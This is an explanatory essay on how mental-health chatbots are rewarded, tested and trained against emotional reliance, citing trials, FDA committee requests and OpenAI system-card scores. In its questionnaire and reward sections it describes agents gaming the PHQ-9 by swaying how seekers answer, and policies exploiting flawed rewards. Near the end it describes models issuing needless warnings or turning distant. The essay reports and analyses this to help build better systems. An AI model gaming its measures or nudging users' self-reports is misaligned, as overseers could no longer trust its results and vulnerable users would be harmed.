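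A trial of a non-AI therapy app offers a better model for measuring whether improvement lasts. WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health* (2026) describes a trial with more than 6,200 university students. Some were offered a CBT app with coaching by text message, and others got a referral to campus services. Students offered the app had fewer symptoms at six weeks, six months and two years. Nearly 75% of them used it at least once, while only 30% of those with a referral reported any treatment in the following six months. Because most of the comparison group reported no treatment, the result doesn't show that the app works better than counseling.

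An agent can affect people's use of other care for better or worse. Someone may see a therapist because the agent encouraged her to, or cancel an appointment because talking to the agent felt like enough. The developer should therefore record whether people started, stopped or put off treatment, and why.

Researchers should count harms separately, because an average improvement can hide people who got worse. Kuta and colleagues report no adverse events, but only 104 people in their trial were assigned a chatbot. Even if the researchers had detected every event, zero among 104 people would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The trial also excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and the Kai trial excluded students with suicidal thoughts, so neither can show how the agent would affect the people most at risk.

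### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

On November 6, 2025, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered an imaginary product, a generative therapy agent that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted:

- comparisons stronger than a waiting list;
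- few exclusions, so that participants resemble real patients;
- measures of functioning as well as the PHQ-9;
- the rate at which the agent misses safety events;
- testing that begins under clinicians' supervision;
- monitoring for overuse and changes in performance after release.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that members were more comfortable with using the agent for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. For an agent sold without a prescription, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and thought it might be important to show that the agent did as well as one with human involvement. None of the three trials described above meets all of these requests. The ChatMind and Kai trials had active comparisons but excluded people at higher risk, and the Therabot trial had close supervision but compared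 the agent only with a waiting list.

The committee only advises the FDA, so its requests aren't binding. They also cover only products intended to diagnose or treat a condition, which leaves out many companions and wellness apps that people use for the same purpose. *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift*, a December 2025 note from the law firm Venable, says the FDA had not yet approved any generative AI tool for mental health. That month, the agency announced TEMPO, a pilot that relaxes certain requirements for selected makers of digital devices, including some for behavioral health, while they collect evidence from ordinary use.

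In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory against using generative chatbots and wellness apps in place of standard mental health care. Vaile Wright, who spoke for the association at the FDA meeting, asked for stronger evidence before and after release. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association went further, telling the committee that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. The Therabot trial had already been published, so she was evidently applying a higher standard than a single trial with a waiting-list control.

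For software that treats a condition, the UK health guidance body NICE expects studies comparing the product with current care and evidence that the benefits appear in ordinary use (*Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, 2018, revised in 2022). In 2025, the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance on which digital mental health products count as medical devices. This depends on the product's intended purpose and what the software does, so a developer who claims their product treats depression takes on duties that a developer of a journaling app may not have.

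Bradley Karlin of the US research agency ARPA-H told the FDA committee that insurers want lasting engagement and measurable outcomes, and worry that generative tools will promote use without clinical value. Time spent with the agent is therefore a poor substitute for the measures above.

### Training on a clinical questionnaire

The first difficulty with simply training the agent to lower PHQ-9 scores is that the developer would have few scores. Suppose 1,000 seekers each have ten conversations with 20 replies from the agent, and 63% complete a PHQ-9 at the end of the month. The developer has 200,000 replies and 630 scores, or about one score for every 317 replies. As with a rating of a whole conversation, the developer can't tell from the score which reply helped.

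The missing scores would distort the training too. In the ChatMind trial, younger people and people who felt positive about AI were more likely to complete the follow-up, so an agent trained on the remaining scores would learn disproportionately from them.

Comparing finished policies is more practical. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, a developer needs about 390 final scores per policy, which means enrolling roughly 620 people for each if 63% finish. A developer could run an ordinary clinical trial like this on two or three candidates, but not at every training step. Training a model to predict the later PHQ-9 score from the transcript would give rewards more often, but it would bring back the errors of inferring a person's state from text.

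The agent can also influence the answers. It might remind the seeker of her two good days just before the questionnaire arrives, or persuade her that exhaustion is normal and not worth reporting. She may not report suicidal thoughts if she expects the answer to trigger an alert. Goodman, a member of the FDA committee, asked whether studies had given the PHQ-9 inside the chatbot or separately, because of the safety implications of its item on suicidal thoughts. As with other ratings, collecting the answers outside the chat is safer, provided a person responds promptly to worrying ones.

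Researchers validated the PHQ-9 on patients whose scores no agent had been trained to lower. Once a developer trains a policy to lower those scores, the earlier evidence may no longer hold. The developer can test this by having clinicians interview a sample of seekers without being told which policy each seeker used. If PHQ-9 scores improve after training but the clinicians' ratings don't, the agent has probably learned to change how people fill in the form.

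A simulated user removes the delay and the missing answers, but the language model playing the user has no real symptoms from the past two weeks to report. It has to invent how often it slept badly from its script and the conversation, so thresholds set for people aren't meaningful for its answers. *TherapyGym* avoids part of this problem by rewarding the agent based on a judge model's scores for counseling skill and safety, and by checking the judge against expert therapists. This helps because experts can assess whether an agent asked a good question, but can't verify that a simulated patient is less depressed.

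*Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) shows how much the choice of items would matter. In its evaluation, a language model answers 5 questions about satisfaction with the session and 13 about the working alliance. The 13 include whether the therapist shared its feelings, let the user know when it was happy or sad, and seemed warm. None concerns agreement on goals or tasks, which make up two thirds of the usual alliance inventory. An agent trained to raise the alliance score could do so by claiming to have emotions, as the relationship-seeking chatbot did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

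## Combining the signals in one reward and testing the result

A rating taken at the end of a conversation is available quickly but can favor soothing responses. A fidelity score rewards good questions but only weakly predicts recovery, and clinical questionnaire results are too late and too infrequent to train on alone. Developers can combine such signals, but they should decide what each one is for before training starts.

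| Role | Suitable signals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the reward | Relief at the end, a follow-up rating, the quality of questions and reflections | The developer can accept some loss on one for a gain on another |
| Hard limit | Asking about suicide, referring people at risk, a cap on signs of dependence | Relief elsewhere doesn't make up for a failure |
| Kept out of training | Symptom questionnaires, contact with other people, clinicians' judgments, a second judge model | The policy hasn't learned to raise these scores |

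A weighted sum can hide which part improved. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built an agent that writes five candidate replies and picks the one with the highest score:

$$U = 1.00\,\text{autonomy} - 1.00\,\text{dependency} - 1.25\,\text{coercion} + 0.35\,\text{supportiveness}$$

Four small language models estimate these qualities from the text. On 200 synthetic test conversations, the agent's average score was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a model trained by imitation. But about four fifths of the gain came from less coercive replies and only a tenth from lower dependency risk, which fell from 2.33 to 2.30. Someone who saw only the total could overestimate how much the risk of dependence had fallen.

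Their method also rejects replies above a risk threshold, which works as a hard limit. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, propose limits that apply over months of use. The developer maximizes a weighted score subject to

$$\text{Dep} \le \delta, \qquad \text{Aut} \ge \alpha_0, \qquad \text{Soc} \ge \sigma_0$$

Dep is the share of upsetting episodes that a user takes to the agent instead of handling them alone or with other people. If she is upset ten times in a month and turns to the agent seven times, Dep is 0.7. Aut is the share of important personal decisions in which her own goals shape the agent's guidance, she judges it for herself, and she accepts it freely. Soc is the change in how connected she feels to other people. The limits should apply to each user, because an average can look acceptable even when a few people take every upsetting episode to the agent.

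In training, developers usually turn such a limit into a penalty, which they keep raising while the policy exceeds the limit. This proposal is still theoretical because developers would first have to collect the measurements it relies on. The separate rule described earlier is still safer for crises.

If a developer checks the held-out PHQ-9 after every training run and keeps whichever version does best, the questionnaire gradually becomes part of the training. It is better to save the most trustworthy measures for the last few candidates.

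### What recent multi-part rewards include

Four recent systems combine several criteria. One of them, *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to reason about the seeker before replying. The 2026 paper on evolving support priorities uses the same name for an unrelated method, so "evolving rubrics" is a clearer name for the later one.

| System | Problem it addresses | What earns the reward |
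|---|---|---|
| COMPEER | Shallow reasoning and repetitive replies | Correct reasoning steps, a good reply and a complete format |
| CARE | Replies that don't follow from an understanding of the seeker | Four reasoning steps in order, ending in the human supporter's strategy |
| ESCRAG-R1 | Warmth without expertise, or expertise without warmth | A reward model trained on seven criteria, plus correct format |
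| Evolving rubrics | Fixed criteria when the seeker's needs change | Criteria and weights written anew for each turn |

Before replying, COMPEER's policy identifies what is happening in the conversation, how the seeker feels and which strategy fits. Wang and colleagues give +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. The reply gets +1 if it is at least as good as a reference reply and −1 if it isn't. The format also gets +1 if correct and −1 if not. If these points are added and the format is correct, a poor reply after three correct steps earns 3, while a good reply after two wrong steps earns only 1. The reward model also misses many errors. Its best version caught 67% of wrong readings of the conversation, 36% of wrong readings of the seeker's emotions and 45% of wrong strategies.

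To discourage repetition, Wang and colleagues divide the reward by a factor that grows as a reply becomes more similar to the conversation so far and to other replies in its group:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{(1+\tau s_{\text{group}})(1+\tau s_{\text{history}})}$$

Here $s$ is similarity, and $\tau$ is close to 0 for short replies. The formula works for positive rewards, but repetition raises negative ones. For example, a factor of 1.5 changes a repetitive reply's reward from −3 to −2. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

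The adjustment still helped overall, raising COMPEER's score on SAGE's simulated users from 36.2 to 48.9. The model had scored 19.1 with imitation alone. But InternLM3, a general-purpose model of similar size, scored 47.5 when it followed the same reasoning steps without COMPEER's training.

CARE gives the policy a reward of 1 if the format, the reasoning steps and the strategy label are all correct, and 0 otherwise. The quality of the reply doesn't affect the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct strategies from 28.6% to 30.3%, and removing the reasoning steps lowered it to 26.3%.

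In one example, a seeker who has lost their job feels like an outcast and suspects that people have been talking about them. Zhu and colleagues criticize the human supporter for telling the seeker not to worry, which they say plays down the concern too early. CARE's reply has almost the same wording, yet they praise it for challenging a distorted belief. The example suggests that a model rewarded for matching ESConv's strategies can still repeat the dataset's premature reassurance.

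The all-or-nothing form suits hard limits better. A developer could give the lowest possible reward to any reply that fails to ask about suicide when clinicians agree that it should, however comforting the reply is. A reward of 0 wouldn't be enough if other replies can get negative rewards.

For ESCRAG-R1, GPT-5-chat scored pairs of replies from three viewpoints. The client's criteria were emotional impact, empathy without lecturing, and alliance. The counselor's criteria were coherent strategy and sound use of theory. The judge's criteria were whether the strategy suited the client and whether the reply addressed the most pressing problem. A pair entered the training data only if one reply was at least as good as the other on all seven criteria and better on at least three.

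This filter prevents warmth from making up for a missed problem. But it also discards every pair in which one reply soothes better and the other deals with the problem better, so the reward model gets no examples of that trade-off. With the full method, the smaller model scored 8.68 out of 10 for emotional impact, compared with 8.19 under ordinary GRPO, but its score for addressing the problem was almost the same (7.56 compared with 7.55).

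A sample conversation in *ESCRAG-R1* shows a similar change. A client asks whether to keep seeing friends whose jokes hurt. The model trained with ordinary GRPO suggests discussing boundaries, while the full system offers more validation, drops that suggestion and asks about feelings. *ESCRAG-R1* presents this as an improvement because it avoids premature advice, but the client had asked a direct question. GPT-5-chat also graded the finished models on the same seven criteria, and the human annotators learned the same scoring prompt. Neither test would therefore reveal a fault in the criteria.

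### Letting the criteria change during a conversation

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that writes a new scoring rubric before each reply. The rubric has three parts: understanding the seeker's situation (cognitive), validating her feelings (affective) and helping her move forward (proactive). If $\bar s_d$ is a reply's average score on the criteria in part $d$, and the weights $w_d$ add up to 1, the reward is

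$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar s_d$$

Suppose a soothing reply scores 1.0 for validation and 0.4 for both understanding and moving forward, while a question scores 0.4 for validation, 1.0 for understanding and 0.6 for moving forward. With weights of 0.45 for validation, 0.30 for understanding and 0.25 for moving forward, the soothing reply gets a reward of 0.67 and the question gets 0.63. If the weights for validation and understanding are swapped, the question gets 0.72 and the soothing reply gets 0.58.

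The rubric model learned from 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 human choices between replies. It gave the most weight to validation early in a conversation and to understanding from about the eighth turn. Training conversations lasted only eight turns, so validation presumably had the largest weight for most of the policy's training. Guidance generally had a small weight, so the learned weights show a shift from validation to understanding more clearly than a final shift to guidance.

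This order may suit many people, but the seeker who no longer sees the point needs a question early. The criteria can correct for the weights if they include whether the reply checks for danger. Developers should therefore test the rubrics on crisis messages before training with them.

On SAGE's test, the new reward raised the score of a policy trained with RLVER's method from 46.5 to 91.4. Giving the three parts equal weights lowered the score to 64.2, and replacing the tailored criteria with fixed ones lowered it to 41.6, so the criteria mattered more than the weights. The measured success rate was 72% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% with GPT-5.5, but all three judges ranked the new reward above the old ones.

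On a separate test of emotional intelligence, all three judges rated this policy less warm than those trained with RLVER's or MICA's own reward. That could be an advantage, since warmer chatbots increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology chose this policy's replies 51.5% of the time, compared with about 24% for each of the other two.

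These four systems were tested on simulated users, recorded conversations or annotators' preferences. None of the tests measured how real users felt right after a conversation or a week later. In their audit for *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang and colleagues found that of the 60 papers that built or evaluated systems, 57 aimed at relief, and that none of the 91 papers they coded followed users over time. They read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some follow-ups.

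### Weighting the follow-up rating

In the earlier example, reassurance lowered a seeker's distress by 2 points at the end of the conversation but left it unchanged from the start a week later. Working on the problem lowered it by 1 point at first and by 2 points a week later. If the follow-up has weight $w$, the reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,g_{\text{end}} + w\,g_{\text{week}}$$

where each $g$ is the improvement since the start. Reassurance earns $2-2w$ and working on the problem earns $1+w$. The second reply wins when

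$$1+w > 2-2w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a weight of 0.2, reassurance still scores higher, at 1.6 to 1.2, but working on the problem scores higher when the weight is 0.5, at 1.5 to 1.0.

The threshold depends on the size of the two differences, so it won't always be one third. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the follow-up rating for each reply. For GRPO, a model would have to predict most of these ratings, and predictions of noisy ratings tend to stay close to the average. If the predicted difference is only 30% of the true 2-point difference, or 0.6 points, the threshold rises to $1/(1+0.6) = 0.625$.

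Missing answers can reverse the result even when the weight looks high enough. In this invented example, the two replies have the same true effects as before, but people's outcomes affect whether they answer:

| Reply | Half of the seekers | The other half | True average improvement | Average among those who answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures her | 1 point better, 40% answer | 1 point worse, 10% answer | 0 | 0.6 |
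| Works on the problem | 1 point better, 40% answer | 3 points better, 10% answer | 2 | 1.4 |

With a follow-up weight of 0.5, reassurance now scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. Most of the people it didn't help have stopped answering, and so have most of those who solved their problem and no longer open the app. Both groups have a response rate of 25%, so comparing response rates wouldn't show that anything is wrong.

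Trials of other digital programs show that nonresponse can differ between groups. In *Effects of a single session low-threshold digital intervention for procrastination behaviors*, people with greater difficulties were less likely to answer the follow-up in the program group, but not in the control group. *Multilevel Growth Curve Analyses of Treatment Effects of a Web-Based Intervention* reports that 49.2% of people offered a stress program answered the follow-up after a month, compared with 67.7% of the control group.

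Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson (2021), in *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research*, explain that standard ways of filling in missing data don't remove this bias when the chance of answering depends on the missing answer itself. Researchers usually can't tell from the data whether this is the case. Goldberg and colleagues therefore argue for sensitivity analyses, which recalculate the result under different assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

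### A test before wide release

The following protocol is a synthesis of the checks discussed so far, not an established standard. It starts with the checks that expose nobody in distress to the new policy:

1. Audit the support strategies of the old and new policies on the same openings, including how often each reassures before asking anything.
2. Run both on a crisis set with explicit, ambiguous and harmless messages that the developer didn't use in training.
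3. Have clinicians compare pairs of conversations without knowing the reward scores or which policy wrote which.
4. Randomly assign consenting users to the old or new policy, with staff ready to help anyone at risk, and measure symptoms, dependence and support from other people weeks later.

The developer should have clinicians review some conversations chosen at random and some that the reward scored especially highly. If clinicians dislike the high-scoring ones, the reward is probably overrating something the policy has learned to produce.

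The number of people needed for the randomized trial depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The earlier figure of about 390 people per group, for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, comes from the standard formula at a 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960+0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 393$$

With the standard deviation of 5.7 found earlier, this difference is about 1.1 points on the PHQ-9. If only 30% of people answer the follow-up, the developer has to invite about 1,310 per group. Reliably detecting a difference in dependence like the one Kirk and colleagues found would take about four times as many people as this trial.

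Inviting more people also doesn't fix selective nonresponse. If the new policy is better by 0.2 standard deviations among the 30% who answer, the overall benefit disappears if it is worse by only 0.09 among the other 70%. With an 80% response rate, it would have to be worse by 0.8 among those who didn't answer to cancel the benefit. Paying for reminders and phone calls to about 490 people per group may give a more trustworthy result than sending one survey to 1,310.

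The developer should analyze each participant in their assigned group, including people who stopped using the agent, as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* did. Testing existing users lets the developer measure dependence before the new policy begins. But a sudden change in a familiar agent can itself upset them, so the developer should warn them and analyze new users separately.

The outcomes should include daily functioning and harms that a symptom scale would miss. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, examined functioning over four weeks among users of Ash and noted inflated self-perception as a possible harm, which an agent that validates too readily could plausibly cause. Their study is useful for choosing measures, but it had no comparison group, and three of the four researchers work for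 Ash's maker.

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down what would stop the release:

- The reward rises while follow-up scores stay flat or get worse.
- The agent asks fewer questions about danger or misses more referrals, even if its average score improves.
- Clinicians prefer the old policy, especially in conversations that the reward scored highly.
- Signs of dependence increase, or people turn to friends and family less often.
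- More users get reliably worse, overall or in a vulnerable group.
- The benefit disappears under reasonable assumptions about people who didn't answer.

The pattern of failures can show what to change. If private end-of-conversation ratings improve but follow-up ratings don't, the reward may need more weight on later outcomes. If the judge's scores improve but the private ratings don't, the developer should fix the judge before changing the weights, because the policy would otherwise still be trained on the judge's mistakes.

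## How developers have trained assistants against emotional reliance since 2025

Since 2025, some companies that make general-purpose assistants have trained their models to discourage dependence, and they can see how millions of people talk to the models they release. Their results show how far a developer can change what a model writes to someone who already seems too attached to it. The results don't show whether rewarding a model for reducing distress makes people dependent, because the companies don't describe training on such a reward.

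OpenAI was worried about what it calls emotional reliance before it had a test for it. AllSides (2024) describes the company's report on GPT-4o's voice mode, in which people testing the model seemed to form a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI noted at the time that remembering personal details can make a model a compelling product but also lead to dependence.

### Defining the problem and training against it

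In October 2025, OpenAI set out a five-step process for sensitive conversations. The company defines the possible harms, starts measuring them, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and the product, and then measures again. The definitions go into detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe these conversations and which replies are good or bad. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from signs that someone is attached only to the model, at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so frequent use alone shouldn't count as emotional reliance.

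More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with its work on reliance, suicide and other mental health risks. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI then post-trained the model, which means it trained the model further after the model had learned language in general. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it trained the model to imitate the clinicians' replies, rewarded the model for following the taxonomy, or did both.

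OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance. This is efficient, but a mistake in a taxonomy would affect the training and the test in the same way. For example, if a taxonomy gives too much credit for mentioning friends, the model will learn to mention them and its test score will rise, whether or not users contact their friends.

OpenAI gives an example in which a user prefers talking to AIs over real people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The reply is good because it isn't cold and the question could reveal that the user is afraid of being judged or has just moved to a new city.

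But the reply would be less useful the thirtieth time. The person who asks the model every night whether her friends are tired of her could spend the month avoiding them, even if the model complied with the policy each time by encouraging her to talk to them. A grader that scores replies would not detect this failure, because the score doesn't depend on what she does after she closes the app.

### Three results from October 2025

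OpenAI reported three improvements in how its updated GPT-5 model handled emotional reliance:

| How OpenAI measured it | Earlier model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | Score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 |
| Clinicians' review of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT use | GPT-5, August version | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

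The first score is the share of replies in which a language-model grader found no content that OpenAI's reliance policy disallows, so the failure rate fell by about 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. As with its self-harm tests, OpenAI chose cases that its models were handling badly, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. This choice also makes some improvement likely, because the cases target the old model's known weaknesses and the new model may have different ones.

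The clinicians found a much smaller improvement. Their 42% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, but it still suggests that they were stricter than the automated grader. A clinician can object to a reply that contains nothing the policy disallows. If the clinicians had judged only 2.4% of the new model's replies undesirable, a 42% reduction would mean that they had objected to only about 4.1% of GPT-4o's, which would be surprisingly low for conversations chosen to be difficult.

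Clinicians also disagree about which replies are desirable. OpenAI reports that pairs of experts agreed 71–77% of the time across mental health, reliance and suicide, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each expert called half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. If each called a quarter undesirable, chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa only about 0.31. A score of 0.976 therefore shows close agreement with OpenAI's policy, but clinicians have no consensus on whether some of these replies are desirable.

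The 80% figure is closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. The estimate also depends on finding the relevant conversations among a huge number of others.

### How many people show signs of reliance

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be around 1.2 million people.

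The two percentages also suggest that most messages from the people flagged show no signs of attachment. If these people send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows signs, and if they send five times as many, about one in 25 does. In either case, a monitor that samples a single message would usually miss the signs, so a developer needs to look at one or more whole conversations.

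The estimate could be too high or too low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would add 0.1 percentage points, which is two thirds of the reported total. It could also miss someone who cancels plans in order to talk to ChatGPT about work but never writes anything that sounds attached. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. The figures also cover a single week, so they don't show how many people develop signs of attachment over a year or how long the signs last.

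### The test in later system cards

OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing and has since reported scores in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The original test graded the model's final reply in a fixed conversation. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, still reports scores from fixed conversations. By May 2026, OpenAI was also reporting results from a second kind of test, in which a language model plays a difficult user over many turns, responding to whatever the assistant writes, and a grader checks every reply from the assistant.

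The simulated conversations are a better test of reliance, because attachment tends to show in how a conversation develops. A model might set a sensible boundary at first and abandon it when the user is hurt. But the change means that a score of 0.95 on one test isn't equivalent to 0.95 on the other:

| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.976 |
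| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Not reported | 0.995 in May 2026, 0.987 in August |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Not reported | 0.963 in May 2026, 0.965 in August |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Not reported | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Not reported | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 0.953 in July 2026, 0.961 for the August version |

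(Instant models answer quickly, and Thinking models reason for longer first.)

The two tests give conflicting results on whether GPT-5.2 Instant was better than GPT-5.1 Instant. GPT-5.3 Instant has two different scores even on the same kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions, explains that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers shouldn't generally compare scores from different cards. A one-percentage-point difference between cards may therefore be meaningless.

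Comparisons within a single system card are safer, and they don't show steady progress. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the share of replies that broke the reliance policy fell from 14.3% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.5% with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then rose to 8.5% with GPT-5.5 and fell to 4.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model may not keep an earlier one's gains, so developers need to repeat the test for every release.

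OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of replies that broke the policy rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The card doesn't give the number of conversations. The increase could be due to chance, but a test that can't distinguish these two rates gives little reassurance that replies didn't get worse.

The scores also count individual replies rather than whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 3.7% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 53% chance of at least one failure. At 0.5% per reply, the chance would be about 10%. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make both figures lower. Developers should also report the share of conversations with any failure, because one reply in which the model claims to need the user may matter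 more than 19 good ones.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about reliance. It reported the same for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in both cases it planned to investigate why its online and offline results differed. They may differ because real cases are rare. If 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment, that is about 300 in a million. Even if the full 3.2-point rise carried over to ordinary use, it would add only about ten bad replies per million messages, which a small online experiment could easily miss.

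OpenAI also uses deployment simulations to predict a model's ordinary behavior before release. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the result automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. This method avoids artificially difficult cases, but because the earlier part of each conversation took place with the old model, it can't show whether a user would have become more or less attached to the new one.

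thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, objects that OpenAI's mental health measures only ask whether the model violated policy. This is a fair criticism. Avoiding a violation is a minimum standard, and a reply can meet it without helping the person at all.

### GPT-6 Astra and users under 18

The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance with simulated users. It also states a rule, which applies to all users, that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. Adults can still talk to Astra about their feelings, and the rule doesn't limit how often.

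OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or believes to be under 18. It trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need more support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counselor or other trusted person. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions.

The August card for GPT-5.6 was the first to include separate scores for these rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance and the model it replaced scored 0.937, which is not a statistically significant difference. Both scores are lower than the 0.961 that Sol got with simulated users of all ages, but the standard for teenagers is stricter and the conversations are different, so the gap doesn't show that the model treats teenagers worse.

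OpenAI built the under-18 rules more fully into Astra's post-training and reports improvement in all six areas tested, including reliance. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These results apply when the protections are switched on. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would get the adult rules, so the benefit also depends on how well OpenAI estimates users' ages.

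### Anthropic's standard and its study of use

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how its Claude models should behave, sets out a general principle that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, relying on Claude for code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

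Judging reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection handles some cases better than a rule based on frequency. A night-shift nurse who talks to Claude before bed and sees her friends at weekends would probably endorse the habit, while someone who has been hiding it from his wife might not. But this standard is hard to turn into a score, because a grader has only the transcript and must guess what the person would think. People can also come to endorse a habit because it has replaced the alternatives.

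Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (June 2025) classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional, a category that includes coaching and counseling. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% counts people rather than conversations and covers only users with signs of attachment, a much narrower category, so the two companies' figures don't show whether Claude's users are more or less dependent than ChatGPT's.

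The same study found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counseling conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end of a conversation, but Anthropic cautioned that this didn't establish lasting emotional benefits.

Character.AI restricted access instead, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November. A ban like this doesn't require the model to recognize dependence or respond well to it. But it also affects teenagers who used the service harmlessly, and some teenagers who were attached to a character lost access to it within weeks.

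### An outside test with a different definition

In 2025, researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, built an independent test called INTIMA, with 368 prompts based on how people describe their relationships with chatbots. The test labels whether a reply reinforces companionship, for example by acting human or encouraging the user to stay, or maintains a boundary, for example by directing the user to other people. All four models tested, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

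Those models are now old, so the result doesn't describe current ones, but it still helps explain why an outside test and a developer's test might disagree. INTIMA measures behavior that could build attachment, while OpenAI's test checks for replies that break its policy. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model writes that it is "really glad" the user enjoys talking to it. INTIMA could reasonably count this as reinforcing companionship and the next sentence, about not replacing people, as maintaining a boundary. OpenAI counts the whole reply as a success.

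Neither definition is clearly right. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a model that claimed feelings and sought closeness increased attachment, which is a reason to count such behavior even before a user seems dependent. But a test that penalizes every warm phrase would favor a model that few people would want to confide in. A developer could run both kinds of test and have clinicians read the conversations where the results differ.

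### When the cure feels like rejection

If a score counts only signs that a model encourages dependence, the model can improve its score by being distant with everyone. A lonely person who has finally described how she feels may experience a sudden reminder that the model is only a program as another rejection. Suggesting that she talk to friends can also hurt if she has just said she has none. Judd and Vaz saw a model withdraw in a similar way as signs of suicide risk increased.

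Developers can test for needless warnings about reliance by using conversations that look like dependence but aren't. For example, a widower might mention that he enjoys his evening chat with the model and that his daughter is visiting on Sunday. The model should just talk to him. If training makes it more likely to warn him about relying on AI, the model's reliance score has improved but its support has become worse. As in crisis detection, unwanted warnings could easily outnumber useful ones.

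An adult may know that a chatbot can't love him and still prefer its company to an evening alone. Correcting him is paternalistic, particularly if the habit isn't harming his life. This is a strong objection to discouraging companionship in general, but it is weaker when he has tried to cut down and failed, because the model would then be helping him do what he already wants.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. When it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to the company, but many of them objected again.

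OpenAI responded to the first protests by making GPT-5 warmer on August 15. The version from that date later scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and served as the baseline for the 80% reduction. Without a score for the August 7 version, we can't tell whether the extra warmth increased reliance. But the users who complained were pressing OpenAI for the kind of warmth that can increase attachment.

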